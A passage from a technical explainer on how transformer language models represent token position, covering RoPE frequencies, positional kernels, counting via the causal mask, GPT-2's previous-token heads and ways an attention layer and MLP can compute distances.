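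The pairs don't have to match the coordinates in any particular way. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mixes coordinates in groups of four before the rotation and unmixes them afterwards, and the score still depends only on the offset. A head could already do this mixing with $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so with the same frequencies the extra mixing adds no new attention patterns. The paper's 1.3-billion-parameter model still averaged 55.7 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for ordinary RoPE. If the mixing caused that improvement, it did so by making good weights easier to find in training.

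A single head with no positional information can't reliably find the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text of an opening marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so they get equal weights, and neither can get more than half of the head's attention.

*Transformer Positional Encodings* (2025) tests the same limitation in a small trained model with one layer, one head and 256 coordinates per token. The model had to copy the letter four places back in random sequences of 32 letters. It reached perfect accuracy with sinusoidal vectors, learned vectors and RoPE, but only 17% with no encoding, compared with about 4% for guessing. Eight layers without an encoding reached 81%, so depth can make up for much of the limitation. The learned position vectors had no obvious pattern, and their success doesn't show whether the model had learned a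 rotation.

### Which frequencies trained heads use

Barbero and colleagues looked for the rotation in Gemma 7B, an open Google language model far larger than the others discussed so far. Each head has 256 coordinates, which form 128 pairs, each with its own frequency. The researchers measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair, which limits how much that frequency can affect the score. Most of the length was in the slow frequencies, but two of the 16 heads in the first layer used the fast ones more than the other heads did. One of the two attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

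Barbero and colleagues tested how closely these heads follow the construction by comparing each score with the maximum it could reach if the query and key were perfectly aligned after the rotation. Scores were roughly 70% to 90% of this maximum in two heads that attend to the current token, but only 18% to 45% in the previous-token head. The researchers expected the previous-token head to fall further short because it has to learn a different angle for every frequency, while a current-token head only has to make its queries and keys equal.

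Even so, the previous token scored at least 10 points higher than the current one at all seven listed positions, so the current token gets less than a ten-thousandth of the previous token's weight. The rotation doesn't have to be exact to work. The evidence is thin, however, since it covers one previous-token head on a few tokens. A check on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the same use of fast frequencies in a current-token head.

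Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested the link between frequency and function more broadly, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. They call a head positional if its scores stay the same when the earlier tokens trade places, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. They prove that a head can't be both unless it spreads its attention evenly. Slow frequencies were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour, as Barbero and colleagues would predict. But the very fastest frequencies were associated with nearly uniform attention, which Barbero and colleagues would not predict.

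This may partly result from how attention was measured. Urrutia and colleagues average attention over blocks of tokens, and a frequency that completes a turn every six tokens could largely cancel out within a block. Their experiment with a one-head toy model is more direct because it controls which frequencies the head can use. The head did well on a positional task only when it could use relatively fast frequencies.

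The slow frequencies matter for finding content at long range. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), zeroing the slow-frequency coordinates of heads that retrieve facts from long texts made recall collapse, while zeroing the same number of fast-frequency coordinates did not.

### Does a model with learned positions rotate them?

The eigenvalues of $M$ can help show whether it acts like a rotation. A rotation generally has complex eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix has only real ones, and it gives the pair $(i, j)$ the same score as $(j, i)$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) ranked the heads of seven models by how complex their eigenvalues are. The strongest previous-token heads ranked near the top in the three RoPE models. They ranked in or close to the bottom quarter in the three models with learned position vectors, including GPT-2 small, and in the one with ALiBi.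 Li concludes that heads in models with learned vectors find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors, much as other heads match similar words.

On a circle that turns slowly, rotating by one step barely changes the vector, so the rotation matrix is almost symmetric. With a causal mask, even an exactly symmetric matrix can find the previous token. For example, suppose one circle turns 45 degrees per position and another turns 90, and $M$ leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by −1/2. The score is then 0.5 at offset 0, 0.71 at offset 1, and at most 0.5 at offsets 2 to 6, so the previous token scores highest in a text of up to seven tokens. The next token would score equally high, but the mask hides it.

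Li's training experiments also suggest that symmetry doesn't stop a head from calculating with positions. In small two-layer models with learned position vectors, the previous-token and induction circuit still formed under a penalty that pushed $M$ towards symmetry, although it took 2.9 times as long. We therefore can't infer much from low complexity in the eigenvalues about whether a head is doing this.

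### Positional kernels

A purely positional head is an extreme case, because most heads combine position with content. If a model adds position vectors to the stream, a first-layer key is the sum of a position part $P_j$ and a content part $E_j$. For a query $q_i$, the softmax turns this sum into a product:

$$e^{\,q_i^\top (P_j + E_j)} = e^{\,q_i^\top P_j} \cdot e^{\,q_i^\top E_j}$$

Rescaling the first factor so that it adds up to 1 over all allowed positions gives the head's positional kernel, which is how the head would distribute its attention if every token had the same content. Suppose the kernel gives 60% to the current token, 30% to the previous one and 10% to the one before that. If the content factor is 4 for the previous token and 1 for the other two, the products are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives final weights of 32%, 63% and 5%.

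The rows of weights in the table above show the kernel of the head on the eight-position circle at two levels of sharpness. The effective number of tokens the kernel covers, calculated as one over the sum of the squared weights, is 5.6 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 10. The same rotation can therefore produce a head that blends nearby tokens or one that copies a single token, depending on β.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, three of the 12 heads have local kernels that cover about the last five tokens. Seven have kernels that decline slowly with distance, and two have kernels that are close to uniform. The shapes stay similar for different query words, and the local kernels move along with the attending token, as the rotation account requires. None of the kernels is as narrow as a previous-token head's. The model's best-known previous-token head is in the fifth layer.

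Kernels can also distinguish heads that otherwise seem to do the same thing. Heads 1, 5 and 10 in the first layer all attend to earlier copies of the current word, but heads 1 and 10 favour nearby copies and head 5 treats copies at all distances almost equally.

The factorisation fits the first layer well. Layer normalisation complicates it only slightly, because the scale used for the division varies little between tokens. In later layers, the separation between position and content is an estimate. Averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts gives a stable kernel, provided the average content is the same at every position. This condition fails at the start of the text, because many heads put much of their weight on the opening marker when they have nothing else to attend to. Excluding the first few positions, the kernels describe the later heads reasonably well, but the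 similarity of their shapes across queries doesn't measure how much of a head's actual attention the kernel predicts.

### When position and content multiply

RoPE heads have no such fixed kernel in general, because $A_m$ and $\varphi_m$ depend on the content of both tokens. Within the same head, one word can attend one place back and another three places back. A first-layer head with added position vectors can't do this, because the part of its score that depends on the offset is the same for all words.

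Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, call the two kinds of encoding multiplicative and additive. To show the difference, they designed a task in which a model has to classify the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence, which requires recognising the words and relating their positions. They also trained the models to count trigger words, a task in which position is irrelevant. The models had six layers, 16 heads per layer and 256 coordinates per token.

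| Encoding | Distance between triggers | Counting triggers |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Hybrid of RoPE and no encoding | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| None | 3.5% | 77.7% |

Among the additive encodings, absolute position vectors did best on the distance task, though worse than RoPE. ALiBi did poorly, and a table of relative distances like T5's failed entirely. The results support the idea that multiplication helps when a task combines words with distances. The counting results are harder to interpret, because the paper's discussion describes RoPE as nearly matching the models without a positional bias, but its table puts RoPE eight percentage points below the model with no encoding.

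The RoPE model processed position almost entirely in one head. When Gu and colleagues set the output of one first-layer head to zero, accuracy on the distance task fell by about 60%, while removing any other head made little difference. The hybrid, where every head has a rotated part and an unrotated part, did not depend on any single head. The researchers see this concentration as a bias in how RoPE models learn, and argue that an early advantage for one head grows as training signals pass down through the layers. Their proof for ALiBi shows only that the signal can cancel out in specially constructed batches of examples, not what happens on ordinary data.

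The task may also encourage the model to concentrate its handling of distance in a few heads, since it requires only one distance. Accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used RoPE. When the researchers changed the task to summing several distances, RoPE models fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on longer sequences. They take this as evidence that the head hasn't learned a general way of handling distance.

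Gu and colleagues also tested whether the models still used position vectors after the first layer. In the model with absolute position vectors, subtracting those vectors from the residual stream lowered accuracy more than subtracting random vectors of the same length. In a model that had both absolute vectors and RoPE, this difference disappeared after the second layer.

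## How do models find the previous token when position vectors are blurred or missing?

The causal mask treats positions differently even in a model without position vectors. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens and the hundredth to a hundred. If a head at position $t$, counting from 1, spreads its attention evenly, it gives each visible token a weight of $1/t$, which identifies the position.

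### Counting with the mask

Kazemnejad and colleagues use this to prove that a model without positional encoding can compute positions in its first layer. Their construction reserves three coordinates of the residual stream. The first is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the marker that opens the text and 0 for all other tokens. The third starts at 0 and will hold the position.

One attention head computes its keys from the first coordinate only, so all the keys are identical and the softmax gives each of the $t$ visible tokens the same weight, $1/t$. The head computes its values from the second coordinate, so only the opening marker contributes to the average. At the fourth token, the head averages 1, 0, 0 and 0, and writes 0.25 into the third coordinate. The layer's MLP then turns $1/t$ into $t$.

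Later heads can calculate with these positions as if the model had received them at the input. In the proof, a second-layer head forms the query $(1, -t)$ and the key $(j, 1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -t\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}j\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = j - t = -(t-j)$$

The score drops by 1 for every place of distance, as in ALiBi with a slope of 1. The head's remaining coordinates can add a content score. This head doesn't find the previous token, since its score is linear in $j$. But the MLP can write other functions of position, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note. If it writes $t^2$ alongside $t$, a later head has both coordinates of the parabola from the previous section and can attend to the token any fixed number of places back.

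Turning $1/t$ into $t$ is the difficult step, because the MLP has to distinguish $1/t$ from $1/(t+1)$, which differ by only about $1/t^2$. The difference is 0.009 at position 10 and one millionth at position 1,000. The proof relies on the result that a wide enough MLP can approximate any function, so it gives little indication of how wide the MLP must be or whether training would find the weights. It also requires a token that appears only at the start, though Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the instructions at the beginning of a prompt could serve the same purpose.

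### Do trained models count?

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 768 coordinates on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. The attention patterns of models without positional encoding were most similar to those of models with T5's table of relative distances, and least similar to those of models with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE. This suggests that models without an encoding learn to use relative distance, but the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one head per layer could account for the similarity.

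The models without an encoding also did best on longer inputs. They had the best average rank across the tasks when trained on examples of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. The researchers then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, in windows of 1,024 tokens. Inside the window, the encoding made little difference. With 1,400 tokens of context, perplexity on one group of files was 2.1 without an encoding, 2.3 with ALiBi and over 250 with RoPE. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over $n$ tokens has a perplexity of $n$.) Much beyond 1,800 tokens, the model without an encoding also deteriorated.

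Some models pick up absolute position from the mask even though they use RoPE, whose rotations depend only on the offset. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They first predicted each head's attention from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. Adding the absolute positions improved the prediction in many heads, but mostly only slightly. In the most affected head of each model, absolute position explained a further 5%, 11% and 24% of the variance.

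Part of the effect comes from the softmax. If the scores depend only on distance, so that $s_{ij} = f(i-j)$, the softmax at position $i$ (counting from 0) divides by

$$Z_i = \sum_{k=0}^{i} e^{f(k)}$$

which grows as more tokens become visible. The rest comes from the residual stream, and particularly from the first token. That token can only attend to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on nothing except which token it is. If every text opens with the same marker, later heads always find the same reference vector there. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's embedding in a Llama model, 40% of this second component disappeared at the earliest positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction uses the same two ingredients, a growing denominator and a recognisable first token.

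The effect is concentrated in the first five tokens. It falls to about a quarter of that size over the next few, then halves, and is small beyond the first 25. Removing the mask eliminated 80% of the effect at the first five positions in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral, but the split between the two sources is approximate because removing the mask also changes the vectors. The rapid decline is expected, since the denominator changes less with each additional token. These results don't show how far a model could count without RoPE, because these models have it and so have little need to learn to count.

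### Running averages resemble their neighbours

A model can also find out which tokens are close without computing $t$. A head that attends evenly outputs a running average of the values, and the averages at positions 9 and 10 contain almost the same tokens. If the values are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the cosine similarity between the average of the first $m$ and the average of the first $n$ (with $m \le n$) is

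$$\cos\theta_{mn} = \sqrt{m/n}$$

The average at position 10 therefore has a similarity of 0.95 with the one at position 9, 0.71 with the one at position 5 and 0.32 with the one at position 1.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found this pattern in six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector, which would be 50% of the time if similarity were unrelated to position. The figure was about 50% at the input. After one layer, it was 98% in untrained models and 89% in models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. After six layers, it was 99% and 82%. The pattern was absent in a comparison model with unmasked attention.

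It was also largely absent when the initial weights were ten times their usual size. Large weights probably make the attention uneven, so neighbouring tokens no longer average over nearly the same values. In the trained models, the pattern weakened towards the last layers, and the researchers suggest that those layers need less information about position and more about other context.

The length of the vectors is another possible signal. In the example above it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models read position from this shrinkage. Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals by training small networks to predict a token's position from each. In layers 2 to 6 of the trained models, predictions from a vector's similarity to the last token's vector had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 with the true position. Predictions from the vectors' variance, which is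 closely tied to their length, had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.55. Neither signal gives the exact position, but some of the models solved their tasks perfectly, so they must have had further information. The researchers also did not test whether the models use the similarity.

*Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask can make attention scores depend on position even without learned parameters, and that these scores tend to favour nearby tokens. This is intuitive for running averages, because averages at nearby positions are similar and similar vectors tend to have large dot products. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* seems to conclude the opposite, that masking biases attention towards early positions, but it follows information through several layers. Suppose three tokens attend evenly to everything they can see. After one layer, the third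 token's vector is an equal mix of all three. After two, it is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the first token is also part of the other two averages. Neighbouring vectors can resemble each other even when most of their content comes from the earliest tokens.

### Toy models without position vectors

A second layer makes order visible because of these same percentages. When both layers attend evenly, the vector at "bites" is 61% "dog" and 28% "man" in "dog man bites", and the reverse in "man dog bites". Irie (2025) notes in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that people who built language models around the time of GPT-2 knew this, and that later papers rediscovered it.

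Distinguishing two orders is easier than retrieving one particular token. In *Sparse attention 2*, Liu trained a single attention layer on the previous-token task without position vectors or an MLP. The model solved the task for two-token sequences with a two-dimensional embedding. Training arranged the token embeddings on a circle, and the learned query and key weights multiply to give a matrix $M$ close to −200 times the identity. The attention score between two tokens is therefore about −200 times the dot product of their embeddings. On a circle, the dot product is largest when the two vectors are the same, so the current token gets the lowest score and the previous token, the only other one, gets a higher score.

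This trick excludes the current token but does nothing to distinguish the others. In a sequence of four tokens, the model can only choose evenly among the first three. Liu gives the best possible perplexity for context length $C$ and vocabulary size $V$ as

$$\frac{C-2}{C-1}\,V$$

This can't be a general limit, because it gives 0 for two tokens and perplexity is never below 1. A model with enough dimensions could also spread its prediction evenly over the $C-1$ earlier tokens, which would give a perplexity of at most $C-1$ for any vocabulary size. The underlying point still holds, since one layer can't favor the previous token over earlier ones.

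In *Sparse attention 7*, Liu stacked such layers and trained a separate model to retrieve each position in a sequence of ten random tokens. One layer could retrieve only the current token. Two layers could also retrieve tokens near the start of the sequence, but still failed in the middle. Adding a third layer or using ten dimensions instead of two didn't change this. The first token's advantage fits the 61% above, and the current token's advantage fits the fact that attention can always find it by matching it with itself. These models had no MLPs or residual connections. When Liu added both, the long stretch of uniformly hard positions became an irregular mix of easy and hard ones.

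That agrees with two results for less restricted models. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Neel Nanda trained a two-layer toy model without position vectors to predict the previous token, and found that it could rederive the missing positions. In the letter-copying experiment from the previous section, a model with no encoding did far better with eight layers than with one. Depth evidently helps, but the last few tokens aren't directly available to such models.

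### Blurring the position vectors of GPT-2

GPT-2 small has position vectors, and in the simplest account, a previous-token head matches each position vector to the one before it. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the first half of the induction circuit this way. In August 2023, Adam Yedidia tested whether GPT-2 small uses this method by averaging its position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20. All the tokens in a group then received the same vector, so a head that relied on these vectors couldn't have distinguished the previous token from its neighbours.

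GPT-2's output barely changed. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. In one prompt, the correct next word was "apple" or "orange", depending on which came first in the last pair of quotation marks. Even with blurred vectors, the model gave the right word a probability of over 99% in both cases. The attention patterns of its main previous-token heads looked almost the same as without blurring.

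Yedidia names these heads by layer and number, starting from 0, so L4H11 is head 11 in the fifth layer. In the first layer, blurring clearly affected only L0H4 and L0H7. L0H7 is the local head that Kamoda and colleagues examined, so some local attention does depend on the input position vectors, although the later previous-token heads don't need them.

With exact positions gone from the input, the mask was the obvious remaining source of information about token order. Yedidia restored the original position vectors and instead prevented every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, even though the intervention didn't restrict that head's own attention. L4H11 therefore depends on something that earlier layers get from the previous token. The intervention doesn't establish what that is, because it blocks both the previous token's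 content and any information about its position.

Yedidia's proposal is that some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, and that this restores the order. A simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose one coordinate of the position vectors just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we blur it in groups of ten. Positions 1 to 10 all become 5.5, and positions 11 to 20 all become 15.5. Now let a head average this coordinate over all visible tokens:

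| Position | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred coordinate | 5.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Running average | 5.5 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

Positions 11, 12 and 13 have different averages because each includes one more copy of the larger number than the one before. In long texts, the difference levels off at about 0.5 per token, half the spacing of the original coordinate. Only the first group remains blurred, since all its averages are 5.5. A coarse position vector and the mask can therefore provide a fine ordering together. Yedidia's experiments didn't settle whether GPT-2's early heads compute something like this.

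### Looking along the curve

The positional information in the residual stream has changed by the time a previous-token head in layer 2 or 3 reads it. Yedidia isolated this information by feeding the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector at each layer. Because the tokens are identical, the remaining differences come from position. He calls the resulting vectors extended positional embeddings, and they hardly depended on which token he repeated.

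In layer 2, the position vectors lie in almost the same three-dimensional subspace as at the input, tilted by only 8 to 10 degrees, and they again form a helix. But the helix is different, so a head that relied on the input vector for position 200 would fail to locate that position in layer 2. Early previous-token heads use these later vectors. When Yedidia averaged them in groups of ten just before L2H2, the head's attention pattern became much worse, whereas the same blurring at the input had almost no effect.

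In the construction from the previous section, a head turns the position vectors so that the score peaks at the target. L2H2 appears to work differently, because its scores near the attending token rise with position. Yedidia explains this with a query that points along the tangent of the curve, in the direction of increasing position, rather than at a particular place on the curve.

On a circle with a step of $\omega$ per position, such a query gives the score

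$$s_{ij} = \sin(\omega(j-i))$$

This is still a rotation, but by a quarter turn, so the scores peak a quarter of the circle ahead of the attending token, where the mask hides everything. By itself, the rotation would give the current token the highest visible score. But L2H2's scores have a dark line along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, because the head lowers the score of any token whose embedding matches the attending token's. Liu's one-layer model learned to do the same.

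Here is the whole calculation for a circle of 100 positions, with an arbitrary penalty of 0.5 for a match:

| | Next token | Current | Previous | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| With self-match penalty | 0.06 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| With mask | hidden | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.19 |

The previous token now has the highest score. This method is less direct than pointing the query straight at the previous position, but the score gap is much larger. With the direct query, the neighbours on either side would score only 0.002 less than the previous token. With the tangent, the token two places back scores 0.063 less, a gap about 30 times as large. As $\omega$ gets smaller, this gap shrinks in proportion to $\omega$ instead of $\omega^2$, because the tangent uses the steep part of the score curve rather than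 the nearly flat part around its peak.

The larger gap matters because, as Yedidia reports, token embeddings and other outputs leak into the position directions in these layers, so a head that depended on a tiny difference would often pick the wrong token. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Song and Zhong's finding that position and context are nearly perpendicular, because leakage from individual tokens would mostly end up in the remainder they leave after separating out position and context.

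Even so, the attention is not very sharp. With β = 18 and a text of 40 tokens, the previous token in the example gets 67% of the weight and the one before it gets 22%. This happens to be close to the real L3H3, which gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined.

The self-match penalty should also make the head fail when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then matches the current one and is penalised too. Yedidia saw the previous-token pattern fail at such a repetition, including in L4H11, which depends on the earlier heads.

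The tangent explanation applies only to tokens near the attending token. On a circle, the sine starts rising again a quarter of a turn back and reaches its maximum three quarters of a turn back, so a head that used a single circle would attend more to those distant tokens than to the previous one. Other directions, such as the one that stretches the circle into a helix, would have to lower those tokens' scores, and Yedidia doesn't work out how.

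### One head that combines the others

Yedidia averaged the attention of each head in GPT-2 small at every offset over a number of prompts. In 69 of the 144 heads, the average was highest for the previous token. Most of these heads also attend substantially to other tokens, but L4H11 puts roughly 99% of its attention on the previous token.

L4H11's scores also differ from those of six earlier heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7), which all have the dark line at the current token. L4H11 has a bright line at the previous token instead. So it raises the previous token's score directly rather than eliminating the alternatives.

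A head can find the previous token by matching if earlier heads have already copied information about that token into the stream at the current one. The query then contains a trace of the previous token, and the best-matching key is that token's. Each early head copies a blend in which the previous token has the largest share. Together, these blends could identify it much more reliably than any one of them. Yedidia describes L4H11 as aggregating the earlier heads' signals. Consistent with this, averaging the extended vectors in groups of ten just before L4H11 did little damage, unlike with L2H2.

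Li concluded from the low eigenvalue ranking of GPT-2's previous-token heads, described in the previous section, that they match neighbouring position vectors. But if Yedidia is right about L4H11, that head may not be calculating with positions at all. The early heads might not stand out in such a ranking either, since the tangent needs only a few dimensions and the symmetric self-match penalty could occupy most of the rest.

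Induction heads copy text with the help of earlier heads that record each token's predecessor. To see what L4H11 does for the rest of the model, Yedidia gave GPT-2 a text to copy that contained the words "ninja", "turtle" and "pirate". After "ninja", the model gave the correct next word, "turtle", a probability of 99%. Yedidia then changed L4H11's attention so that its output would mark "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and doubled that output. With these changes, GPT-2 gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

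Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changed. Yedidia guesses that later layers also use the output of the early previous-token heads directly, so L4H11's output has to outweigh theirs. The experiment shows that L4H11's output can redirect copying in the predicted way, but that the model doesn't normally depend on this head alone.

All of this evidence comes from one author studying one model on a small number of prompts, mostly by looking at individual attention patterns. The blurring results are the most secure because the effect is large and the alternative is clear. The tangent and the self-match penalty are an interpretation of the scores. An easy test would be to remove the penalty from the weights, which should make the early heads attend to the current token. Nobody seems to have published this test or a replication of the circuit in another model.

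The closest independent evidence concerns attention sinks, a different behaviour of the same model. Like many transformers, GPT-2 small directs a large share of its attention to the first token, whatever that token is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied this in 300 texts of 40 tokens from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 56% of their attention on average.

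They traced this to the position vector as transformed by the first layer's MLP. Swapping the transformed vectors of the first two positions cut attention to the first token from 56% to 3.5%, while swapping the original vectors at the same point left it at 56%. Later layers therefore use the transformed vector rather than the original, much as Yedidia concluded from his blurring experiments.

Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the transformation to the first MLP, while Yedidia attributes it to early heads that attend evenly across the text. We can't use the attention sink to choose between these accounts, because the first token can attend only to itself, and averaging over one token changes nothing.

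## How can attention and an MLP measure the distance between two positions?

A previous-token head attends at an offset fixed by its weights. Sometimes a model needs a distance that varies with the input, such as how far back the current word last appeared. Attention can find the earlier copy by its content, but this match doesn't give later layers the distance, which they need as a number or as a vector that represents one.

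The value vector at token $j$ is the same for every token that attends to it, so it can't contain the distance. A head can copy $p_j$ to the attending token $i$, where the residual stream already holds $p_i$, and a linear map can then subtract one from the other. But the difference depends on where the tokens are as well as how far apart they are. On a circle of radius 1 with 100 positions, going from position 20 to 23 gives a difference of (−0.18, 0.04), while going from 45 to 48 gives (−0.04, −0.18). These two vectors are perpendicular, even though the distance is three in both cases, so the model needs a nonlinear step to get the same distance from both.

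### Measuring along the tangent

*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, a post from October 2025, describes one way to measure this distance. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the difference between two nearby position vectors points roughly along the tangent, and its length is roughly proportional to the distance. To compute the distance from this difference, the MLP only needs information about which part of the curve the positions are on.

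In one construction, reference points called sentries sit at equal intervals along the curve. Two attention heads write $p_i$ and $-p_j$ into a separate subspace of the residual stream, where the vectors add up to $D = p_i - p_j$. The original position vector stays readable elsewhere in the stream.

Each reference point $r$ has a pair of neurons. The formulas below are a reconstruction from the post's description in words:

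$$g_r = \alpha\,(p_r^\top p_i - c), \qquad n_r^{\pm} = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_r \pm t_r^\top D)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector $t_r$ has length 1 and points along the tangent at $r$. The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ make $g_r$ positive if $r$ is the closest reference point to $i$, and negative otherwise. If $g_r$ is always larger in size than $t_r^\top D$, both neurons of a pair are on or both are off. Subtracting one from the other gives $2\,t_r^\top D$ when they are on and 0 when they are off. The MLP adds up these differences, and dividing by twice the spacing $v$ between neighbouring positions gives the distance:

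$$i - j \approx \frac{1}{2v}\sum_r (n_r^+ - n_r^-)$$

Suppose the circle of 100 positions, where $v$ is about 0.063, has a reference point at every fifth position, with $\alpha = 100$ and $c = 0.987$. When a token at position 23 attends to position 20, the closest reference point to the token is 25, and only its pair of neurons is active. For this reference point, $g_r$ is 0.511 and $t_r^\top D$ is 0.184, so the two neurons have the values 0.695 and 0.328. Half their difference, divided by 0.063, gives an estimated distance of about 2.92, compared with the true distance of 3. If the active reference point were at 20 instead, the estimate would be about 2.98.

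The reference point at 20 does better, although 25 is closer to the attending token, because the error depends on the midpoint of the two tokens. On a circle with a step of $\omega$ radians, the estimate is

$$\frac{2}{\omega}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\omega(i-j)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\omega\left(\frac{i+j}{2} - r\right)\right)$$

The midpoint here is 21.5, which is 1.5 places from 20 and 3.5 from 25.

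The pairs make the calculation robust to noise in $g_r$. If other information in the stream raises $g_r$ by 0.2, the neurons have the values 0.895 and 0.528, and their difference is unchanged. The author compares this to a twisted-pair cable, which carries a signal as the difference between two wires so that interference affecting both cancels. But noise in $D$ doesn't cancel, because the two neurons receive it with opposite signs. Halfway between two reference points, noise may also switch on two pairs or none instead of one.

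The method works only for short distances. With these constants, the switches are reliable up to a distance of seven. Even with perfect switches, a reference point at the attending token would give the same estimate, 9.4, for distances of 10 and 40, because the curve bends back. Two stretches of the curve also must not come close together, or a reference point would respond to tokens on both. A longer curve needs more reference points, each of which uses two neurons, and the example already uses 40.

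According to the post, GPT-2 appears to measure distances between repeated tokens this way, but the post presents only a toy version that leaves out most of the details. It shows that one attention layer and one MLP are enough to measure these distances. It doesn't show that GPT-2 does it this way, because it doesn't trace the circuit through GPT-2's weights or test it by intervention.

### Multiplying sines and cosines

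If a model can multiply, it can measure distances all the way round the circle without reference points. The two position vectors contain the sines and cosines of $\omega i$ and $\omega j$, and four products of these give a vector for the distance:

$$\cos(\omega(i-j)) = \cos\omega i\,\cos\omega j + \sin\omega i\,\sin\omega j$$
$$\sin(\omega(i-j)) = \sin\omega i\,\cos\omega j - \cos\omega i\,\sin\omega j$$

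For positions 23 and 20, the cosine and sine of the distance are 0.98 and 0.19, which is the position vector of position 3. The distances 10 and 40, which the tangent method does not distinguish, have the same sine but cosines of 0.81 and −0.81. This method puts the sine and cosine in the residual stream, where later layers can use them. An attention score can also equal the cosine of a distance, but the head uses that score only as a weight.

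The best-studied trained example adds two numbers instead of subtracting two positions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The model has 128 coordinates per token, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It quickly memorised the 30% of number pairs used in training, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to solve nearly all the others.

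Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding places the numbers on circles with five main frequencies. For each frequency $w$, the MLP's output contains $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$. The final matrix turns these into a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$. The cosines for all five frequencies reach their maximum together at the correct answer and mostly cancel at other answers.

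The products are visible in the weights. For one frequency, the direction that should carry $\cos(w(a+b))$ contained 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines. In the ideal formula, the two coefficients are equal. In each of the ten directions, a single term in $a+b$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Removing the five frequencies left the model no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Subtraction needs the same four products with different signs, so the same method could also compute differences.

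### Do trained networks really multiply?

Later papers dispute where these products come from. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock, since it adds angles like the hands of a clock. They argue that networks with constant attention weights use a different method, the Pizza, which only averages the two vectors:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

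The average lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. The MLP then has to double the angle, which gives the same result in both cases. ReLU neurons can do this without multiplying their inputs, because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds a component with twice the frequency. If many neurons do this to shifted copies of the wave, their outputs can be combined so that mainly the doubled frequency remains.

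The drawback is that the factor in front of the vector can be zero. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to zero, so the network can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. It needs other circles, on which these numbers aren't opposite. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 33% of sums right, compared with 91% for three circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the single-circle outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

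A Pizza network for distances would have the same problem, but for different pairs of positions. To subtract, it would flip the sign of one sine before averaging, and the factor would become $\cos(\omega(i+j)/2)$. On the circle of 100 positions, it couldn't measure the distance between two positions whose midpoint is 25 or 75, where the factor is zero.

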